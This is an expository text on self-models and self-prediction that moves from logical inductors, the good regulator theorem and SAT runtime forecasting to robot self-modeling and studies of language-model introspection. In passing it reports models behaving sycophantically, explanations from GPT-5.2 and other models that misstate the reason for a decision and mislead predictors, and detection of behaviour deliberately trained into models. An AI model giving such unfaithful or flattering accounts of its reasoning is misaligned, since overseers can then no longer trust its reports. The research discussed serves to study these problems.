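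These guarantees hold only in the limit, and nobody can compute when they will take effect. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. The program could then decide whether any sentence was provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and the other for a price that was still too low after the calculated day. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. But no program can decide provability in general, for the same reason that none can solve the halting problem.

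A logical inductor could also set its prices at random for the first billion days and still meet the criterion, which ignores any finite stretch of bad prices. So the theorems do not guarantee that it will know the scheduler's formula by day 40, or its own price for a particular sentence on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their program "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and does not choose what to think about. It is important because it shows that a computable reasoner can have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without contradicting itself, which the paradoxes had put in doubt.

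### How far ahead to trust one's own predictions

Knowing what one believes about the future does not tell one how far ahead those beliefs will remain accurate. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that no agent can work this out in general. The argument concerns chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the starting error is ε, errors grow at a rate λ, and the agent can tolerate an error of δ, then its predictions fail after a time of at most

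T = (1/λ) log(δ/*C*ε),

where *C* is a constant. For example, if a forecast starts with an error of a millionth of a degree, errors grow tenfold every day, and *C* is 1, the error reaches a tenth of a degree after five days.

Ganguly claims that a consistent reasoner cannot compute its own prediction horizon for every such system, but only sketches a proof. In the sketch, the agent would have to check its predictions at every future time, which would amount to solving the halting problem. But an agent that knows the growth rate and the other quantities in the formula also knows a time by which its predictions must fail, so it doesn't have to check beyond that time. Ganguly also appeals to Gödel's second theorem, but that theorem is about consistency, and the paper does not derive the claim about forecasting errors from it.

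The broader conclusion is still correct, for a simpler reason. Suppose an agent predicts that a lamp will flash every second, and a hidden controller makes the lamp do so until some program stops. The prediction holds as long as the program runs. A general method for finding how long such predictions hold would therefore solve the halting problem, even if nothing in the world is chaotic.

An agent can still estimate its horizon by comparing its earlier forecasts with what happened, as weather forecasters do, but the estimate may fail when conditions change. Sometimes it can also check whether the conditions for a prediction still hold. For example, the scheduler can check whether a new exam list still has the form that the formula assumes, and ignore the formula if the list does not.

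## Compact self-models that work

The scheduler's formula for its own running time leaves out almost everything about the program, but it takes only a few machine steps to evaluate and is exact for the lists it fits. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove a well-known theorem in control theory, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. If they were right, any system that controlled itself well would seem to need a self-model, and useful models like the scheduler's should be common.

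### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. Suppose a lamp has to keep a room equally bright under a sunny, cloudy or dark sky. The brightness depends on the sky and on the lamp's setting. Conant and Ashby measured success by the *entropy* of the outcomes, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as outcomes become more varied. (By this measure, a room that is always equally dark is as well regulated as one that is always bright.)

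The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that under a cloudy sky the best possible regulator sometimes chose "low" and sometimes "high", and that these gave different levels of brightness. Always choosing the setting that leads to the more common level would reduce the entropy, so the regulator was not the best possible. All the settings that a best regulator uses under a given sky must therefore give the same brightness.
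2. If they all give the same brightness, the regulator can drop all but one of them. This leaves exactly one setting for each sky.

The actions of the simplest optimal regulator are therefore a function of the system's states. Conant and Ashby called this function a model. They accepted that an optimal regulator might not be a model, but only if it was "unnecessarily complex".

John Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that this makes "model" a very weak notion, since a regulator that just copied the state of a complicated system would count as a model of it. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it doesn't have to infer it. Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that a real model must also make predictions that represent parts of the system and that an agent can use to guide its behaviour.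 The lamp could satisfy the theorem with a light sensor and a switch, without predicting anything.

According to Wentworth, a regulator does need a model when it must prepare for many different problems without knowing which one it will face. In his setup, the regulator receives some information early and some later, acts only after it has both, and must store as little as possible in between. The later information determines which problem it faces. If the possible problems are varied enough, every difference in what the early information implies about the system matters for at least one of them. The regulator must then store the probability of each possible state of the system, given the early information, and nothing more.

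Neither version guarantees a self-model. If we apply Conant and Ashby's theorem to a part of the scheduler that regulates the rest, such as a routine that chooses the ordering, that routine is a model of the rest, not of itself. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) explicitly covers systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal keeping its temperature steady. It shows that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs that it updates consistently as it receives new information. But these beliefs are about its environment, even when the animal regulates itself, and they may be trivial. A doorstop does its job and has only one state, so an observer can credit it with a single belief that never changes.

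Pivovarov (2026), in *TEVSER*, extends the original theorem to living things by treating the models in all of an organism's regulators as its self-representation, an assumption that the theorem doesn't prove. At the lowest level of the theory, the regulators work independently, so a cell might control its acidity and salt content by separate mechanisms and have no part that could be used to answer a question about the whole cell.

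A stronger theorem applies to agents that can pursue many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that can carry out long sequences of subgoals almost as reliably as possible. By asking it to choose between carefully designed goals and watching what it does, an outsider can work out how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. If the true probability is *P*, the agent can handle *n* subgoals, and its failure rate relative to the best possible agent is at most δ, the estimate is wrong by at most

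√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 1/2 and δ = 0, the error is at most 10 percentage points with 51 subgoals and 5 points with 201. An agent that aims only at the next step need not contain such a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot see everything and to agents that act partly at random. However, the method recovers how the environment responds to actions, not how the agent selects them.

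### What a useful self-model needs

Since none of these theorems guarantees a useful self-model, someone has to design one, or the system has to learn it. Such a model should meet five requirements:

1. It costs less to use than the process it predicts.
2. It keeps the variables that matter for some purpose and leaves out the rest.
3. It answers what-if questions.
4. It reports how uncertain its answers are.
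5. It changes when the system changes.

The first requirement avoids the main problem with self-simulation, which is that the forecast arrives too late. The second applies to models of all kinds. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model of the world has to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

In *Prediction Machines*, Minsky described a machine, Seer, that meets the third requirement. Seer has rules stating that action X in situation A leads to situation B. To consider X, it temporarily replaces its view of A with a description of B, while one mechanism blocks its actual view and another stops it from acting. It can then apply another rule to B to look several steps ahead before choosing.

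Conant and Ashby noted the need for the fifth requirement, since the best regulator of a slowly changing system must change with it. The scheduler's formula meets the first three requirements for a narrow family of lists, but it gives no measure of uncertainty and would become wrong if someone edited the program.

### Solvers that forecast their own running time

Researchers have tested forecasts of running time that take little computation most thoroughly on solvers, which are programs for the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false, and the solver must find values that meet all the conditions or show that none exist. Many scheduling problems can be written this way. Solvers vary enormously in speed, and one that is fast on a given problem may be far too slow on the next.

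Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, built a program that contains several solvers and forecasts how long each would take on a new problem. In outline, the 2007 version works like this:

1. It briefly runs one or two solvers, in case the problem is easy. In the version for all types of problem, the first of these solved 43% of the problems within five seconds.
2. If the problem is still unsolved, it measures 48 features, such as the number of variables, the number of conditions per variable and the progress that solvers make in trial runs of about a second.
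3. It enters the features into a fitted formula for each solver, which gives the logarithm of that solver's running time.
4. It runs the solver with the best forecast. If that solver crashes, it runs the next best.

The basic formula is a weighted sum of selected features and products of pairs of features. Xu and colleagues chose the weights by *ridge regression*, which minimises the squared errors on past problems plus a small penalty for large weights. They used the logarithms of running times because the times range from milliseconds to weeks. They stopped any run that reached 1,200 seconds and used the model to estimate how long it would have taken. They then refitted the model with these estimates, and repeated the process until the results stabilised.

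On a mixture of all problem types, SATzilla averaged 159 seconds, including the time spent computing features, while the best single solver averaged 389. It won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition. Xu and colleagues found that removing a solver could improve results, because a bad forecast might otherwise lead SATzilla to choose that solver.

Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, measured the accuracy of such forecasts for 11 solvers on 35 sets of problems, testing only on problems not used to fit the model. On one varied set, the running times of the solver Minisat differed by a factor of almost a million. The best method, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, was typically wrong by a factor of just under three, and ridge regression by a factor of about ten. Even ridge regression's accuracy had been enough for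 SATzilla to win its medals. Five to ten well-chosen features often worked as well as the full set.

Making the forecasts also takes time. SATzilla spent an average of 14 seconds measuring the features of industrial problems, and on 19% of them it reached its 60-second limit and fell back on a default solver. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) reports that on such problems some features can use up more than half of the total time allowed. SATzilla's designers therefore added another forecast. According to *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (2011), the program first predicts how long measuring the features will take, and this prediction needs no forecast of its own.

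A forecast can also be accurate about the wrong variable. *Comparing classical and quantum QUBO solvers* (2026) examined solvers for a type of optimisation problem, including some solvers that may finish without reaching the target. Ranking the solvers by predicted running time picked the preferred one on 85 of 90 new problems, but always picking the same solver did just as well. The model predicted how long a solver would run but not whether it would succeed, so it didn't help in choosing one.

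People still have to supply much of the theory behind these models. Xu and colleagues wrote that finding good features generally takes an expert who knows the problem. *Using Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Algorithm Selection in Constraint Optimisation* (2026) adds that these features take a lot of work to design and often fail to carry over to other kinds of problem. Neural networks can now learn directly from a graph of the problem, but *GraphBench* (2025) still describes hand-designed features as the state of the art for SAT.

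### A forecast for the exam scheduler

Suppose the university wants a forecast for lists that don't quite fit the scheduler's formula. A programmer who understands why the program gets stuck could choose a single feature, the *gap*. To find it, the scheduler looks for an exam that clashes with at least three earlier exams, then counts the exams between it and the latest one it clashes with. In the original list, Zoology is the exam and Chemistry is the latest earlier exam it clashes with, so the gap is ten, the number of language exams between them.

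The scheduler has records of four runs, with gaps of 4, 6, 8 and 10. They took 0.0379, 0.221, 2.95 and 17.7 seconds. In the second and fourth, one student took both Danish and Art, which shortened the search. The straight line that best fits the logarithms of these times is

log₁₀(seconds) = 0.457 × gap − 3.29.

Each extra exam in the gap therefore multiplies the forecast by about 2.9. The university also has a more careful program that takes 2 seconds on any list of this size. The scheduler passes a list to that program whenever its own forecast is longer than 2 seconds. The table shows the results for five more lists, in which no language student takes any other exam.

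| Gap | Forecast | Scheduler's actual time | Program chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.035 s | 0.038 s | scheduler |
| 6 | 0.28 s | 0.33 s | scheduler |
| 8 | 2.3 s | 3.0 s | careful program |
| 10 | 19 s | 27 s | careful program |
| 12 | 156 s | 239 s | careful program |

The scheduler alone would take 269 seconds for all five lists, and the careful program alone would take 10. Choosing by forecast takes 6.4 seconds, plus a few thousandths of a second to measure each gap. The forecast for the last list is 83 seconds too short, but this does not affect the choice. For the list with a gap of 8, a slightly lower forecast would have led to the wrong choice, adding only one second.

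The forecast fails if Calculus becomes "Mathematics". The gap is then 11, so the forecast is 55 seconds, but the scheduler never gets stuck and finishes in about 0.002 seconds. The four records give no sign of this, because Calculus caused the trouble in all of them. SATzilla's first step would help here. If the scheduler always ran for 0.1 seconds before making a forecast, it would finish this list without needing one.

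A margin of error also has to be based on suitable records. Hutter and colleagues' best models give a range of likely times with each forecast, but a range based on familiar problems may be far too narrow for unfamiliar ones. Varied records may be hard to find for timetabling. *Educational Timetabling* (2022) notes that the standard test problems for one type of university course timetable have quite similar features. Twelve of them, from a 2007 competition, each have either 200 or 400 events to schedule.

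The fitted line does not conflict with the halting theorem, because it covers only one program and can be wrong. If the scheduler hands over any list it has not finished within 2 seconds, a bad forecast wastes at most those 2 seconds, even on a list that would have taken millions of years.

### Robots that learn their own bodies

A robot's designers can give it a model of its body, but the model becomes wrong when a part breaks. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson addressed this problem in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006). Their robot had four legs, eight motorised joints and sensors for body tilt. They did not give it a model of how its parts fitted together.

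The robot made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several candidate models that could explain the result. It then chose the movement whose outcome the models disagreed about most, because the result would eliminate the most candidates. This method produced a model with the correct arrangement of parts more often than choosing movements at random. After sixteen movements, the robot used the best model to work out a gait in simulation, then tried it on the floor. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and worked out a new gait that allowed for the damage.

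This self-model meets most of the five requirements. The robot could test many gaits in simulation without the time and wear of physical trials, and disagreement between the candidates showed where it was uncertain. But the researchers had specified what kinds of parts it might have, so it could only find bodies made of those parts.

In 2022, Boyuan Chen, Lipson and colleagues removed much of this prior knowledge in *Fully Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*. Cameras recorded a robot arm as it moved at random, and a neural network learned to predict whether the arm would occupy a given point in space if its joints were at given angles. The predictions were accurate to about 1% of the arm's workspace. The arm used them to plan movements around obstacles, and could detect and locate damage to itself and then update its model. These what-if predictions cover many tasks that the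 researchers did not have to specify in advance, but they do not cover how heavy the arm is or how hard it would hit something.

Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson simplified the equipment in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2025). Their robot learned its shape and movement from brief video of itself. It could use this model to plan movements, detect when its body no longer matched the model, and recover from damage by learning again. Also in 2025, Sizhe Lester Li, Vincent Sitzmann and colleagues published a method in *Nature* that learns how each motor command would move each visible point of a robot. The method works even for soft robots, which engineers find hard to describe with equations, and after training, it needs only one camera.

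These robots learn models of their bodies but not of the programs that control them. A robot may predict exactly where a given command will move its arm and still have no model of which command it will send.

### A simplified model of attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks that the brain has a compact model of its own attention. In his attention schema theory, *attention* is the competition in which some signals in the brain become stronger at the expense of others. The brain controls its attention partly by using a simplified model of it, the attention schema, much as it uses a model of the arm to control the arm. The schema represents what a person is attending to and what is likely to follow from that, but leaves out the neurons and the competition between signals. Graziano argues that people describe awareness as something without physical substance that takes hold of objects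 because they are reporting what this simplified model contains.

In a 2021 study, Andrew Wilterson and Graziano tested whether such a model would help an artificial agent catch a falling ball on a noisy display. The agent saw clearly only inside a small window that it could move. It learned to follow the ball when it also received a representation of the window's position, but failed to learn without one, although in principle it had enough information to do so. This supports the claim that a controller of attention benefits from a model of attention, but does not show that brains have such a model or that it explains awareness. Because the researchers supplied an accurate representation, the study also gives no evidence that leaving things out is what makes a schema useful.

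A model can leave things out and still be useful. Passengers can change trains at the right station using a railway map that omits the hills. The omission causes an error when someone uses the model to answer a question that depends on what it leaves out. The gap, for example, ignores where Calculus comes in the alphabet. This did no harm for the five lists in the table, but it made the forecast about 29,000 times too long when Calculus was changed to Mathematics.

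By this standard, if Graziano is right, the attention schema is accurate enough for steering attention towards a voice in a crowded room, though it misrepresents what attention is made of, which people seldom need to know. People make a more practical error when they use their idea of attention to predict what they will notice. In 2000, Daniel Levin and colleagues described to people changes in short films and photographs that most viewers in earlier experiments had missed, such as a scarf that disappears between shots. Most of the people they asked were confident that they would notice.

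## What tests on language models show

A language model such as GPT-4o or Claude is a program that continues a text one piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which its developers adjust during training. As the model processes a text, each layer turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones, called activations. Engineers can record every weight and activation, so they have a complete description of the model, which nobody has of a person.

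The exam scheduler can open the file that holds its own code, but a language model normally receives only text, which does not include its weights or activations. Anything it reports about itself must therefore come from its training or from its processing as it answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for such systems. The model may do so only because it was trained to, without inspecting itself.

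Language models are a useful test case because researchers can run experiments on them that are impossible with people. They can train a second model on exactly the same evidence about the first, or change the first model's activations and see whether its account of itself changes too.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2025), Binder, Chua and colleagues designed the main test of whether a model has privileged access to its own behaviour. They trained two models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, on the same examples of how Llama answers, then asked both to predict Llama's answers to new prompts. If the examples contain everything useful, Llama should have no advantage, and GPT-4o might do better because it is more capable. If Llama does better, it is probably using something that the examples do not contain.

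Each question was about a property of the model's response to a prompt, since a model asked for the whole response could ignore the question and just respond to the prompt. For example, one question was what the second character of the model's response would be to the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would continue it with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Other questions were whether the model would give an even number, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. Each model was trained on 30,000 examples from six sets of prompts and tested on six other sets. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

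Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%, while Llama reached 36.6% at predicting GPT-4o. Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with only 31.8%. Because each model beat the other at predicting itself, a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. More training would not have closed the gap either. Binder and colleagues varied the number of training examples and found that GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama barely rose after 10,000 and levelled off at 35.2%.

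The self-trained models also predicted their own uncertainty better. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time, and a well-calibrated model would predict "a" with that probability. On a task like this, Llama's average error in predicting itself was 23 percentage points before training and 8.7 after. GPT-4o's error in predicting Llama was 21.3 after the same training. The training examples showed only Llama's most likely answer to each prompt, so neither model could have learned the other probabilities directly from them.

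In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new questions about itself. This also changed its answers to other prompts. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. A memorised list of facts would have gone out of date, so whatever the model used to predict itself had at least partly changed with its behaviour.

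Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. The earlier layers would work out "Fuji", as they would if the prompt stood alone, and the later layers would pick out the "u". This would explain why another model given the same examples does worse, since it has different layers, and why the advantage disappears on longer tasks. To write a story, a model runs all its layers again for each new piece of text, and it cannot fit hundreds of these runs into the single run that answers a question. The trained models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, and GPT-4o could not predict even the third word of its output better than by always guessing the most common word.

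The training brought no consistent improvement on most other tests of what a model knows about itself, or on tasks where copies of a model have to coordinate their answers. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point. In the first version of *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) also tested whether models could predict their own sycophancy, the tendency to agree with an opinion the user has stated. Self-trained and cross-trained models were about equally accurate, at 74.5% and 76.5% respectively.

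The successful tests therefore show that a model has privileged access to some of its short answers and a limited ability to predict them, but not that it can explain why it would say "Fuji". If the simulation hypothesis is right, predicting an answer also takes at least as much computation as giving it, because the model has to work out the answer first.

### Knowing oneself or resembling oneself

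Llama's advantage over GPT-4o might also arise because no other model is as similar to Llama as Llama itself. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) controlled for similarity in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models' knowledge of language in two ways. They asked each model questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and they calculated the probability the model assigns to the sentence, which requires no self-report. If a model has privileged access to this knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of another model with almost the same knowledge. Song, Hu and Mahowald found no evidence of this.

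The two studies do not contradict each other. Song's models had no training in reporting on themselves, and Binder's models also did poorly before they had such training. But Binder and colleagues chose to pair models that behave differently, so their results do not show how well a near-copy of Llama would have predicted Llama. If the models predict their own behavior by simulating themselves, a near-copy could do almost as well, much as a twin might guess her sister's restaurant order by asking herself what she would have. Llama would still predict itself better than GPT-4o could, because it runs the kind of computation that produces the behavior, but it would not need to observe anything about itself to do so.

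The result looks even weaker under a stricter standard. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that another paper by Song and colleagues proposes that a system introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Anyone who can ask Llama what it would say to a prompt can also give it the prompt and read the answer. This takes about as much computation and is almost always right, whereas Llama's prediction is right about half the time.

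The standard is too strict as a definition of privileged access, which is defined relative to outsiders who have only behavioural evidence and cannot run the system. It is still a good test of whether a self-report is needed. A model's forecast of its next word has little practical use, but a forecast of what it would do in a situation that nobody can safely set up might be valuable.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

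A model that understood its own behaviour should also know what that behaviour depends on. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), using mistakes and oddities that arose in ordinary use. They sampled 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts and had another language model look for unexpected behaviour. That model then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to test which edits made the behaviour more or less common.

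In one case, a user asked the model Gemma 3 to explain a short program containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Gemma gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed `max` and `min` as `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

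Experiments like this supply questions with known answers, such as "If the parameters had other names, would your description change?" Karvonen and colleagues took the correct answer to be "yes" if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was at most 15. They left out the cases in between.

To test for privileged access, they trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 23,944 such questions about Qwen, and did the same with questions about Llama. On well over a thousand new questions about each model, the other model predicted its behaviour as well as it did itself. All four trained models came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model that had no such training and only read the conversation.

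The training still taught the models something about themselves. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B moral questions in which the user had stated an opinion, and asked whether its verdict would have been different without the opinion. It had not trained on questions of this type. Before training, it answered "yes" every time. Afterwards, it answered "yes" in 82% of cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of cases where it had not. It did less well on exam questions with a planted hint, answering "yes" in 83% of cases where the hint had changed its answer and 53% where it had not.

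A self-model can therefore be useful without privileged access. Qwen learned what affects its answers from examples of its behaviour, as an outsider would, and could apply this to new cases.

This experiment does not refute Binder's, because self-simulation would hardly help here. To find out by simulation whether new parameter names would prevent the mistake, Qwen would have to work through two long responses, and preferably many samples of each, before giving its one-word answer. Karvonen and colleagues also report a result that is harder to explain. Belinda Li and colleagues asked the same two models whether removing a hint would change an answer, and did find privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model may first have to learn the general pattern of its behaviour, which takes more examples when the behaviours are so varied.

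Training a model to answer questions about itself also changes it, so it may describe itself as it was before the training. Binder and colleagues dealt with this by training the second model on the first model's behaviour after its self-training. Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty that kept Qwen's other behaviour almost unchanged. This did not make its predictions more accurate, so these changes were probably not hiding a large advantage in self-prediction.

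### Giving a predictor access to the activations

Karvonen and colleagues also directly tested whether access helps. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 the same questions about Gemma and let it consult one of three tools that translate Gemma's activations into words. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them freely, and the third lists the concepts that seem to be active.

They scored the predictions by how often Opus gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that mattered than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Opus scored 0.814 from the conversation alone, and 0.810, 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. Two other predictors also did no better with the tools, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the free descriptions.

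The tools' descriptions usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it led to, but rarely the connection between them. The free descriptions stated the cause outright for only three of 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set for themselves, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Changing the default setting of an unrelated tool removed the behaviour, which showed that Gemma had copied the name from there. The descriptions of Gemma's activations were about famous streamers, of whom xqc is one. After seeing these descriptions, Opus concluded that the default setting did not matter, although it had leaned towards the right answer before.

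This resembles the microprocessor study, in which a transistor's activity could track the brightness of a dot without helping to set it. But better tools might find connections that these missed, perhaps in the weights, which these tools did not read. The predictors also could not change an activation to test its effect, because that would have been close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The same kinds of tool have helped investigators find behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In those cases, the activations often contain an unusual concept that nothing in the prompt would explain.

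### Explaining a decision to someone else

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps other models predict its decision in a similar case. They gave 18 models short descriptions from seven datasets and asked questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave the company. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer to a case that differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

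If *A* is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *B* their accuracy with it, the score is

(*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*).

The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation produces. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it has produced 9 of a possible 30 points, so its score is 30%. A misleading explanation has a negative score.

The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average. They helped most with predictions about diabetes and least with moral dilemmas, and some were seriously misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led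 all five predictors to the wrong answer.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The results, averaged over the three best models in each family, were:

| Models making the decision | Score with their own explanations | Score with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
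| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations were better than those from another model, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues took this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Access to their own written reasoning might have helped some models, but Gemma, which writes no reasoning before it answers, also had an advantage.

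The advantage is consistent but small. Another model's explanations scored 88% to 95% as high, so most of the benefit came from having any plausible reason for the answer. Without explanations, the predictors were wrong about 30% of the time, so a 4.3-point difference in the score means about one more correct prediction per hundred.

Even without introspection, a model's explanations might predict its own behavior better than another model's would. Suppose that GPT-5 associates chest pain with heart disease more strongly than Claude does. This association would influence both GPT-5's diagnoses and the reasons it gives for them. Its explanations would then fit its later diagnoses better than Claude's would, even if GPT-5 never examined how it had reached the first diagnosis.

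Mayne's outsider also saw only one answer by the model whose decision it explained, whereas Binder and Karvonen gave theirs thousands of examples. An outsider that had studied GPT-5's earlier diagnoses might have learned its habits and explained its decisions as well as GPT-5 did. The studies' conflicting findings on privileged access could therefore all be correct. A model may have an advantage over an outsider that has seen little of its behavior but not over one that has seen enough of it, except on questions that the model can answer by simulating itself.

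Karvonen and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested free explanations. Explanations from models without special training did not help others predict those models' behaviour. After models were trained on the results of thousands of investigations, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. Mayne's cases were simple classifications from a list of features, while Karvonen's were unexpected behaviour in long conversations, so a model that can usefully explain the first may not be able to explain the second.

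### Noticing a planted concept

The tests so far concern what a model does, but Lindsey asked whether models can report what is going on inside them, using a technique he calls concept injection. To represent the idea of capital letters, for example, he recorded a model's activations as it read a text in capitals and subtracted its activations on a comparison text. He then added the difference to the model's activations in another conversation, where he told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one.

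Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought, and said that it seemed to involve loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best of the nine main models, but they succeeded only about 20% of the time, and only when Lindsey chose the right layer and strength for the injection. Singh and colleagues describe Claude's false alarms, in which it reported a thought when none had been injected, as very few. A report from Claude would therefore usually be right in this experiment, but the lack of a report would be only weak evidence that nothing had been injected.

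Lindsey requires a self-report to meet four criteria. It must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would lead to a different report. The state must also influence the report internally, so a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output does not qualify. The fourth criterion is that the model must represent internally that it is in that state, and the report must come from this representation. A model that says "love" because someone has stimulated the part that produces the word "love" would fail this last criterion. Lindsey accepts that his experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet it.

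Another experiment tested whether a model knows which words it meant to say. Lindsey made it look as if Claude had answered a question with the unrelated word "bread". When asked, Claude said the word was an accident. But when he added the pattern for bread to Claude's activations from before the answer, Claude accepted the word as its own. It was apparently checking those earlier activations to decide whether it had intended the word. Changing them made it claim a choice it had not made, somewhat as people defend choosing a photograph they did not choose.

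These experiments are good evidence that models have some access to their own states, because the models could not have inferred the injected pattern from the text, but they are not evidence of understanding. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that the mechanisms may be shallow and specialised. The models also added details that nobody could check, such as the claim that the thought felt too intense.

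### Two conditions for introspection

In a May 2026 paper, Singh and colleagues set two conditions for evidence of introspection. First, the test must require privileged access, so that nobody could pass it using only the model's input. Second, the model's report must come from *second-order* computation, which represents something about the model's other representations, such as that an answer was a guess. Deciding whether a film review is positive uses a model's activations but does not count as introspection, because the judgement is about the review.

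Singh and colleagues first applied the privileged-access condition to an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues. Ji-An's team had measured a certain pattern in a model's activations for sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and labelled each sentence by the pattern's strength. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could label new sentences fairly accurately, which seemed to show that it could observe its own activations. But in one version of the experiment, the pattern distinguished good behaviour from bad, which a model can judge from the sentence itself. When Singh and colleagues built the pattern from randomly shuffled labels, so that it no longer matched the sentences' meaning, accuracy fell to roughly that of always choosing the more common label.

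In a second version, a simple classifier did at least as well as the model, using only the numbers that represent each word before the first layer processes them. Singh and colleagues found the same problem when they studied how models handle prompts that contradict what they know, such as one implying that the capital of France is Rome. The task was to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly the model's activations favoured each city. Gemma 3 was right 48% of the time about Paris, the true answer, and 42% about Rome. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time about Paris and 50% about Rome.

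These controls show that the original experiments did not establish access, but the models may still have it. Even a system that can observe an arbitrary pattern may fail to learn it from a limited number of examples.

Concept injection meets the first condition, but Singh and colleagues asked what the models detect. In Lindsey's experiment, a model's activations were altered in the same trials in which something was unusual, so a correct report could mean that the model had detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. When they could choose only between an injected thought and nothing, both often reported an injected thought in the new trials too.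 That may be a reasonable answer, because the prompt had in a sense planted a thought. But when "the prompt was manipulated" was added as an option, they still could not distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection. Llama performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that neither had happened.

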